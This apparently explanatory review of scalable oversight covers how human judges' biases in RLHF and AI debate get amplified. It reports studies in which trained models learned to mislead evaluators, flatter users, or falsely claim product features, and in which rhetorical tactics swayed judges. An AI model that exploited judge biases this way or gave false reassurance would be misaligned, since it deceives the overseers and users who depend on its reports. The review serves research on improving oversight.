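# Training human judges and automating moderation to reduce bias in the oversight of AI

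## What judges do in the oversight of AI, and what bias means there

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. Several of its methods end with a judge reading an AI's answer or argument and giving a verdict. The judge is usually a person, and people's verdicts are influenced by an answer's length, its style, the order in which it appears, and their own prior beliefs, none of which affect whether the answer is correct. AI developers train systems on these verdicts, so a system can learn errors that judges make consistently.

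Some training needs no human judge. Unit tests can check code, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. The result serves as the reward, the number a system is trained to increase. Even then, work that fails the intended task may pass an incomplete test, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. No unit test exists for a policy report or advice about a lawsuit, so developers ask people to judge such work. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage, from choosing the training data to monitoring finished systems in use.

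### From a verdict to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a person comparing two outputs. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. With a language model, the person compares two answers to the same prompt. People are slow and expensive, so developers then train a second model, called a reward model, on these choices. It scores answers in place of the judge for the rest of training. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that people need to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. Finally, developers adjust the AI system so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

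The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. If judges pick the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, the reward model has to reproduce that rate, which it can do only by scoring the longer answer about 0.41 higher.

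Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the final step does in an idealised case. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward reward. If the system started out giving the long and short answers equally often, it gives the long one 60% of the time at β = 1, about 88% at β = 5 and about 98% at β = 10. The judges favoured the long answer only 60–40, so the stronger skew at higher β comes from the training.

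Sycophancy, the tendency of a system to endorse what the user already believes even when it is false, is harder to compute than length. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases any behaviour that correlates with high reward in the original system's answers. To check how often reward favours sycophancy, they took a set of factual questions in which the user states a mistake. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When Shapira and colleagues picked the best-scoring of many answers to those prompts, sycophancy rose with the number of answers to pick from. On the remaining prompts, it fell. Optimisation pressure is therefore harmful only when the reward favours bad behaviour, and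 in RLHF the reward's bias comes from the judges.

Some of that tilt may arise because judges prefer answers that match their own beliefs, including misconceptions they share with the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that systems learn more flattery when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers.

### Steady errors and scattered ones

Bias here means a systematic pull on judges' verdicts from something unrelated to correctness. It matters more than noise, which is random error such as a misread line, a slip of the finger, or a guess between answers the judge could not tell apart. Noise moves every choice rate toward 50%, which shrinks the gaps between scores but does not reverse them, and the pattern becomes clear again with more data. With bias, more data only gives a more precise measurement of the bias.

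*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model could tolerate many random errors in its labels. The model still scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with a quarter of its labels randomised, and 0.757 with half randomised. Its score dropped to about the level of guessing only when all the labels were random. Systematic shifts in how the ratings used the scale also did little harm, so the danger of bias can be overstated. This is probably because a rater who marks everything slightly too generously doesn't change the order of the answers. A consistent error becomes dangerous when it favours a feature that the system can produce more of, such as length, confidence or agreement.

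*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise in preference data as uneven, with disagreement concentrated on complex and ambiguous prompts, where oversight most needs a clear signal. Some of what looks like noise may also be systematic bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters who work under strain. If the effects of strain are independent across raters and have no consistent direction, they average out. But if working conditions shift everyone's judgement the same way, averaging will not remove the bias, and checks on agreement between raters will not catch it, because the raters do agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no findings yet.

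### Debate and consultancy

All of this assumes that the judge can usually tell which answer is better, but on some tasks judges cannot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) defines hard-to-supervise tasks as those on which human judgement of correctness is systematically flawed, and gives AI safety research as an example. Collecting more verdicts from the same people does not help on these tasks.

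The best-known proposal for such tasks is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In their example, two AIs debate where the judge should go on vacation. One answers Alaska, the other Bali, and the judge likes the sound of Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali side replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska side has no answer, Bali wins. The judge can decide without knowing anything about passport offices because each side has a motive to bring up whatever the other leaves out.

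In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, with a 50% chance that the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer. A judge who guesses is therefore right half the time. In the vacation case, a consultant assigned to defend Alaska mentions the passport, nobody brings up the expedited service, and the judge books Alaska.

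Whether debate does better depends on a premise from Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. Suppose one side claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge cannot count them, but if the total is wrong, the count for the lower half or the upper half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to the bad half. The first side then has to give counts for each half of that range, and the opponent points again. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. With perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick checks can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. By looking at one side's answer and evidence, the same judge could settle problems in the class NP, which is believed to be far smaller.

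The original argument had a gap, since an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to make its case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols that avoid this. No similar theorem covers the judge, though. The proofs assume the judge is a fixed procedure that gets the last small step right, but human judges may get that step wrong.

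A toy experiment in the 2018 paper suggests that a dishonest debater can exploit a judge's weaknesses. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time; with debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. But the judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly across the digits, while the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. The classifier was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9, probably because the debaters could not show blank pixels, which would have ruled out an 8.

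### Whether people are good enough

Of the weaknesses in human judges, Irving and colleagues worried most about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. If one side opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the judge may never consider the other side's argument.

A year later Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that no amount of machine learning research could settle this. They describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who gives way when someone points out the bias could reach better verdicts through debate than alone. But a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias would reward the debater who feeds it, and the best debater for that judge might be "quite malicious". They suspect there is a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it fails, but they admit that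 this is an intuition and that nobody knows which side of the threshold people fall on.

Irving and Askell proposed experiments with human debaters in place of AI systems, on questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. Their own informal attempts gave mixed results. When two people argued over whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal only one pixel of it, the honest debater won most of the time, though Irving and Askell could not tell whether that would carry over to training an AI. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who sat through the whole exchange sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about what the question was, which the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions along the way. They also insisted that the debaters in such tests be skilled,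 because honesty beating only clumsy liars would be little evidence about a system that has practised.

Language models can now act as the debaters, and researchers have begun testing them in that role. Michael reports that human judges who had not read a story were more accurate about it after a debate than after a consultancy. Google DeepMind, using weaker language models as judges, found no such gain on some closed-book questions. Liu and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it.

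### Discernment and leaning

Suppose that a training course makes judges reject more wrong answers. They may have become better at telling right from wrong, or they may just have started rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for problems of this kind, keeps the two apart. Call it a hit when a judge accepts a correct answer and a false alarm when a judge accepts a wrong one. Then

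- sensitivity, d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), measures discernment;
- the criterion, c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms))/2, measures leaning.

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the judge accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones. The judge leans toward accepting answers when c is negative and toward rejecting them when c is positive.

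Here is a made-up judge before and after a course.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (hits) | 85% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted (false alarms) | 45% | 26% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Criterion c | −0.46 | 0.06 |
| Verdicts right, if half the answers are wrong | 70% | 72% |
| Verdicts right, if one answer in ten is wrong | 82% | 70% |

The course's organisers could truthfully report that acceptance of wrong answers fell by more than two fifths, but d′ has hardly changed. The judge has become more sceptical without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether that helps depends on the share of answers that are wrong. The judge looks slightly better in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, but does clearly worse where most are correct.

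The same arithmetic applies to debate, where the judge picks a side. A hit is choosing the first speaker when the first speaker is right, and a false alarm is choosing the first speaker when the second is right. A negative c then means that the judge favors whoever speaks first. A bias that starts out in c can also lower d′. A preference for long answers affects only c when right and wrong answers are the same length. But once an AI learns to pad its wrong answers, false alarms rise while hits stay the same, and d′ falls.

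### Three remedies

Judge training uses instruction, practice and feedback meant to make a human judge more accurate or better calibrated, so that the judge's stated confidence more closely matches how often the judge is right. It combines naturally with selecting people who already judge well. Automated moderation puts software between the AI and the judge to enforce rules, check evidence or change how the arguments appear, but the judge still gives the verdict. An automated judge is a language model or other program that gives the verdict itself. This removes human weakness from the verdict but allows judge hacking, where an AI wins approval by exploiting the program's errors instead of being right.

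A moderator shapes what the judge sees, while an automated judge gives the verdict. But a moderator that deletes an argument may, in practice, decide the case. Irving and colleagues already expected a model of the human judge to rule on most debates during training, because human time is expensive. Such a model learns from human verdicts, so it can also learn the judges' biases.

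## How far bias moves people who judge AI debates

The harm from a judge's biases depends partly on how much debaters can sway verdicts by exploiting them. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured this by having language models argue 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic that added no evidence. Then 369 people judged one debate each. The side using the tactic won 59% of the verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if the tactics had no effect.

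### Four stories and four tactics

The debates covered only four stories, minor mysteries about a missing quarterback, a necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. In the necklace story, for example, the clue against the culprit is that her pointed heels dent carpet, while the innocent colonel wears a baggy suit with large pockets.

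Each debate had six speeches, in which the two sides took turns laying out the facts, arguing their case and rebutting each other. Debaters could interpret facts from the story but not invent any. The judges never saw the story, so they depended on what the debaters chose to tell them. They earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

Each story had one plain debate. Liu and colleagues made the others by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal with one of four tactics: anchoring (tying everything back to the first account the judge heard), fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or verbosity. They gave the tactic to the true side in half of these debates and to the false side in the other half, which separates the tactic's effect on judges from the effect of being right.

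The analysis models the chance that a judge picks the first speaker as σ(α + βX), where σ is the S-shaped function also used in reward models. X is +1 when the first speaker has the tactic, −1 when the second speaker has it and 0 in a plain debate. The α term reflects how often judges pick the first speaker in a plain debate, and β measures the effect of the tactic. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, so the first speaker wins 69.3% of the time with the tactic and 52.0% of the time when the opponent has it. The main result is half of that gap, a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

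None of the four tactics had a significant effect alone.

| Tactic | Shift toward the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Only about 75 people judged each tactic, which is too few to detect effects of this size reliably. The estimated effects are all in the same direction, and a test found no significant difference between them (p = .956). So the experiment supports the claim that tactics like these work on average, but it doesn't show which ones work better than others.

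### What the shift means for accuracy

Judges did poorly even in the plain debates, naming the culprit about 51% of the time. They were right about as often in the manipulated debates, where the tactics helped the true side as often as they hurt it. Accuracy in those debates works out at roughly 60% when the true side had the tactic and 43% when the false side did.

Tactics probably sway judges most when they have little else to go on. If the effect (β = 0.366) were the same on every question, using the tactic would raise a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 59%. But an honest debater with a 90% chance of winning would still have an 86% chance against an opponent who used it. Nobody has tested whether the effect stays the same on easier questions.

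A tactic that shifts judges toward whoever uses it doesn't by itself favour falsehood. If both debaters learned to pad their speeches, the effects might cancel. Such tactics undermine debate if the lying side gains more from them, which seems likely for fallacies, since a debater with good evidence has less need of bad logic. Liu and colleagues never gave both sides a tactic at once, so their results don't show whether the lying side would gain more.

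Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. People who correctly spotted which side was using a tactic chose that side less often than others did, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

### The advantage of speaking first

The largest effect in the data came from speaking order, which Liu and colleagues had not set out to study. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%.

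These results look like a strong bias toward the first speaker, but they can't establish one because the order never changed within a story. The true side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the other two, so the effect of order can't be separated from differences between the stories. If the second pair was harder, accuracy would have dropped even without an order effect. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the quarterback story to 29% on the briefcase story. Verdicts from six language models on the same plain debates are weak evidence that order did matter. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second, so the second pair was, if anything, easier for them. But people and models may find different stories hard. Running each debate in both orders would be an inexpensive way to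 settle the question.

Speaking order also complicates the main result. In the plain debates, 71% of judges picked the first speaker. That share fell to 50% when the second speaker was given a tactic, but it was 67% when the first speaker was given one, so having a tactic brought the first speaker no gain. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference between the speakers could be due to chance. Still, the average benefit of 8.6 points may combine a large benefit for the second speaker with little or none for the first.

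### How far the result carries

Liu and colleagues selected their examples of jargon and padding for their effect on language models. They showed each manipulated debate to the six models, kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved toward the side with the tactic and none moved away, and regenerated the rest. The 8.6-point figure is therefore too high as an estimate of how much ordinary wordiness sways a judge. It may be too low as an estimate of what training would produce, because training selects much more strongly for whatever sways the judge.

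The debates also lacked rebuttals to the altered speeches, and rebuttal is supposed to protect the judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the bad logic. The experiment shows that judges don't filter out these tactics unaided, but it doesn't show how much a good rebuttal would help.

Detective stories are short and self-contained, and few people hold prior beliefs about fictional characters, so the study could not pick up errors that come from such beliefs. The study also used only four stories. The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 reflects chance variation in who took part, and doesn't cover how much the effect would vary with new stories, let alone with scientific claims or legal advice.

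Even so, a 59 to 41 preference matters, because training can amplify it into near-certainty, as in the earlier example of long answers.

### Whether such tactics arise without instruction

The Brown debaters used these tactics because their prompts told them to. The best-known evidence on whether a system would pick up such habits on its own comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models by RLHF without instructing them to mislead anyone. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

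The study used two reward models for the story questions. A general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models, and a task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar stories. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because human checkers in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each program.

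| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct, yet people approved of their work more often. If about half the answers were wrong, the figures for the general reward imply that people nearly lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.1), so greater leniency alone doesn't explain the extra approvals. Wen and colleagues found that arguments for wrong answers had become more coherent and seemed better supported, while faulty programs had become harder to read and more likely to pass people's own tests. When they trained the models on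 true correctness instead, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less often.

For a while this was the standard example of a system learning to fool its judges under normal training. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training setup had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. By their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward models were never given the story. Under these conditions a model can't learn to be right, so it can only learn to sound more convincing.

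Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model that could read the full story, and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of correctness. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, it learned little and didn't show the original pattern. They tested only this one setting and did not repeat the human study. They also found cut-off text in roughly a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

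Wen and colleagues defend the setup in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

The reply has some force, but the story results are still not good evidence about ordinary training. They show how a model behaves when it mostly can't know the answer and its judge can't check it. In scalable oversight, the AI may well know the answer while the judge can't check it, and neither team tested that combination on the stories. The programming results come closer, since the model could read most of the problems in full and its reward came from weak tests. That makes them better evidence, though they come from one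 small model and ten students.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they note that production systems trained on their users' feedback have already learned to mislead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, give an example from a simulated shop, where an assistant answers questions about products and the customer can see only the price. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, a small model claimed that a product had the requested feature in 84.5% of the cases where it had no information about that feature, up from 20.9%. Where its data showed that the feature was absent or unsuitable, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These beliefs changed much less than its claims, so the false claims came less from confusion about the products than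 from the model no longer reporting the information it had.

Another language model classified the claims, and the assistant was small and is now old, so we can't infer much about current systems from the exact rates. But nobody had told the assistant to mislead customers. Training reinforced false reassurance because it pleased people who couldn't check it.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on how persuasive AI can be when someone does ask it to persuade. Its four studies included 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than randomly chosen laypeople did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers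 from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and had done paid research on them.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

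When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The 13 conditions differed in other ways too, so these comparisons don't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasion. Even with the limit, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by nearly 10 points.

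Listeners rarely noticed falsehoods, which is the more worrying result for oversight. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Persuasion affected behavior as well as stated opinions. In the fourth study, the AI and professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

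These experiments resemble consultancy more than debate, since nobody argued the other side. They also measured agreement with policies, which have no established correct answer, so a shift in opinion was not necessarily a mistake. An opponent could challenge some of the 37 claims but would struggle to answer them all in the same amount of space.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters for elections, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because a judge gives the verdict as soon as the argument ends, and the verdict is already in the training data by the time the effect wears off.

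## The case for training and selecting human judges

The 369 people in the Brown experiment judged one debate each, so none of them could learn from a mistake. Supporters of judge training think judging is a skill, and that people can do much better if they practise, find out which of their verdicts were wrong and work out why. The best judges can then take the most important cases.

### Who has proposed it

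In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who worked on debate at New York University (NYU) and the AI company Anthropic, proposed training judges extensively on subjects where someone can check the answer, then having them judge debates on much harder ones. He doesn't expect ordinary users to sit through debates. He would reserve the method as a last resort for verifying that a system is safe or that less resource-intensive ways of getting true answers work. That presumably takes far fewer verdicts than everyday training does, so he thinks "a very small, very heavily trained group of judges" could be enough.

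These judges should report 50–50 if one side argued better but never gave fully convincing evidence. Many debates would then end undecided, which Bowman accepts as long as the confident verdicts are right. The advantage is that when anyone relies on an answer, a person has understood why it is correct.

A member of the audience objected that the winning strategy in a debate might be to hide falsehoods where human judgement fails. Bowman agreed that this was a real worry, but he suspects that a careful judge who repeatedly loses to the same fallacy, and is told each time what went wrong, will eventually stop falling for it. If some flaws can't be corrected, he said, debate won't work, and science and democracy are probably in trouble too. But science can take decades and thousands of people to correct an error, while a judge has only one debate, so the comparison is less reassuring than it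 sounds.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) make a more specific request in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, their report on the NYU study that Bowman worked on. They want skilled judges who are not experts in the subject, and would give them calibration training and continuous feedback. They would also train the judges on hard questions that exploit cognitive biases, or on which the judges start with strong, mistaken beliefs. The resulting verdicts would train an AI judge, which people would keep checking on new subjects. A small group could then shape a very large number of verdicts, but any bias its members share would affect just as many.

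Julian Michael, one of the study's three joint first authors, later put more weight on the number of people involved. In *Empirical Progress on Debate* he says that language models aren't very good at judging or debating, so debate probably needs many people and the kind of investment that RLHF already gets. The two positions may be compatible, since Bowman was talking about checking systems in special cases, while Michael wants to use debate to train them.

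The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has taken up the problem of bias in human oversight but has not endorsed training and selecting judges as the remedy. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda lists limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error, and covers how to design evaluation pipelines that reduce it. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal led from the institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask how to interpret and correct for biases in human feedback. Training judges is one possible answer to both questions, but so is changing how arguments are presented or adjusting verdicts statistically afterwards. When UK AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, it put total funding at £27 million. That total covers all kinds of alignment research, so it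 doesn't show how much will go to work on judges.

### How to train a judge

Most training plans start with practice and immediate feedback. The trainer picks questions with known answers, hides the information that would settle them, and has the judge decide from the arguments alone. Then the trainer reveals the answer while the judge still remembers what seemed convincing.

One NYU debate shows what a judge might learn this way. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a science-fiction story, sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued that he wanted scapegoats, the other that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements the judge leaned 70–30 toward the second answer, complaining that the scapegoat side's evidence never mentioned arms. It did, and the judge admitted the mistake a round later. By the end the judge was 99% sure of the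 correct answer, scapegoats, because that side's quotations came from later in the story and the opponent hadn't contested them. A trainer could use the transcript to teach judges to reread a quotation before faulting it and to track which claims have gone unanswered.

Frame-of-reference training uses cases like this to teach a shared standard. Psychologists developed it for managers who rate employees. The trainer explains what a rating should depend on, then shows examples of good and poor work with experts' ratings and reasons. Trainees rate new examples, compare their ratings with the experts' and discuss the differences. For debate judges, the examples would be transcripts with good and bad verdicts, including verdicts that reached the right answer for a bad reason.

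Researchers on debate have disagreed, though, about what standard judges should apply. The original proposal required judges to vote against any debater they caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters make mistakes too. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had said something false and its opponent had exposed it. The researchers asked judges only to estimate which answer the question's author had marked as correct, but the judges still came to punish obvious lies.

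Trainers can also warn judges about specific biases, such as the tendency to favour long answers. This takes little effort, but recognising a tactic may not lead to better verdicts, and in the Brown experiment it didn't.

A checklist of steps that judges must complete before giving a verdict could target the errors seen in the NYU debates. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they had stopped right after changing their minds. They had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% and misread the question in 17%. These percentages are rough because judges got only about two dozen debates wrong, and one debate could have several errors. A checklist could have judges restate the question, write down the best point against their preferred answer, and confirm that both sides have had a chance to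 respond to their current reasoning. For the last step, Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first round or after a judge changes their mind.

Finally, organisers can test candidates and keep the best. The NYU judges varied a lot. The top two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this variation was probably luck. If each of the top two judged 18 debates, a judge who is right 84% of the time would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, and 19 people took part in the study. Organisers should therefore test the top scorers again on new debates before trusting their scores.

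### Scoring confidence

Judges in these experiments state a probability as well as picking an answer, because an overseer needs to know which verdicts to trust. Training can reward honest probabilities with a scoring rule. A common one is the quadratic score,

S = 1 − (1 − p)²,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the answer that proves right. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right and says so. The score is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the judge is right and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if not, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If the same judge claims 90%, the two scores become 0.99 and 0.19, and the expected score falls to 0.75.

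A judge gets the highest expected score by honestly stating their chance of being right, whatever that chance is. If the true chance is q and the judge states r, the expected score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². Only (r − q)² depends on r, and it is smallest when r equals q.

Michael and colleagues instead used a logarithmic score, log₂ p, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge requested. This score also rewards honesty but penalizes confident mistakes much more. The table gives the expected scores, before the deduction for extra rounds, for a judge whose real chance of being right is 70%.

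| Stated confidence | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.79 | −0.88 |
| 90% | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| 99% | 0.71 | −2.00 |

Under the quadratic rule, claiming 90% is no worse than claiming to have no idea. Under the logarithmic rule it is worse, and claiming 99% is much worse. The logarithmic rule therefore suits oversight, where a confident wrong verdict does more harm than an undecided one. But a few extreme answers can dominate a judge's average, which makes the score a noisy measure of progress.

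### Training in the two main debate experiments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each worker used debates or consultancies by language models to answer 24 easy questions about magazine articles they hadn't read. Workers saw the right answer after each verdict.

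In the second week, workers were tested on 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories and no longer saw the answers. Khan and colleagues then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other workers, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality, which left 21 judges. They didn't select on accuracy because they wanted to know whether oversight could carry over from easy questions with known answers to hard questions without them, and measuring accuracy would have required the answers to the hard questions.

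Agreement is a risky substitute for accuracy when selecting judges. Dropping dissenters helps when most judges are right, because the dissenters are usually wrong, but when a shared bias makes most judges wrong, it removes the people who resisted that bias. Khan and colleagues later found that agreement and accuracy ranked their workers in much the same way, as one would expect on a task where most verdicts are right. Selecting by agreement would be least safe on questions where judges share a false belief, and the NYU team wants to train judges on some of those questions.

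The confidence training went less smoothly. Workers were confused by the quadratic score they saw during the first week, and many decided it was best to give the most confident answer every time. This lost them little on easy questions, which may be why the idea caught on. A judge who is right 90% of the time loses only 0.0025 points per question by always saying 95% instead of 90%. Khan and colleagues removed the score, told judges to aim for well-calibrated answers, and had them spend an hour or two on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

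The judges then worked through five weeks of trial experiments and a four-week final test of 47 questions, with no further feedback on whether they were right.

The NYU training was much longer and less formal. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. They acted as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. They saw the correct answer after every debate and filled in a form about what had gone right or wrong. While judging, they could see the score they would get if each answer proved correct. A leaderboard ranked them by average score, though their pay didn't depend on it.

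Participants also met regularly to review debates and consultancies that had gone wrong. They mostly discussed consultancy and AI debaters, since they were already experienced with human debates. Some of their advice would help against any opponent, such as confronting a consultant with the best case for the other answer, or not trusting a debater just because it responds politely. Other tips exploited weaknesses of GPT-4, the model they faced, which might reveal the answer it was supposed to argue against if a judge asked it to summarise the whole story. Judges were more accurate when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), whereas dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Tips specific to GPT-4 are of little use against a system without the same weaknesses, and whether training carries over to new tactics is a separate question.

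### What the accuracy figures can't show

Judges in both studies did well, at least by the standards of 2023 and early 2024.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters in the main comparison | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Feedback on verdicts | After every debate, for months | During one week |
| Accuracy with debate | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 74% | 78% |

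Neither study had an untrained control group, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy came from training. Khan and colleagues' 60% baseline is for judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers, so the rise from 60% to 88% measures the effect of the debates rather than training.

Selection could explain much of the result. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people recommended for their reasoning and then dropped nine. Most of the NYU group were competitive debaters before the study began. The task also helped, because software in both experiments confirmed which quotations came from the story, so even judges with little practice had some firm evidence.

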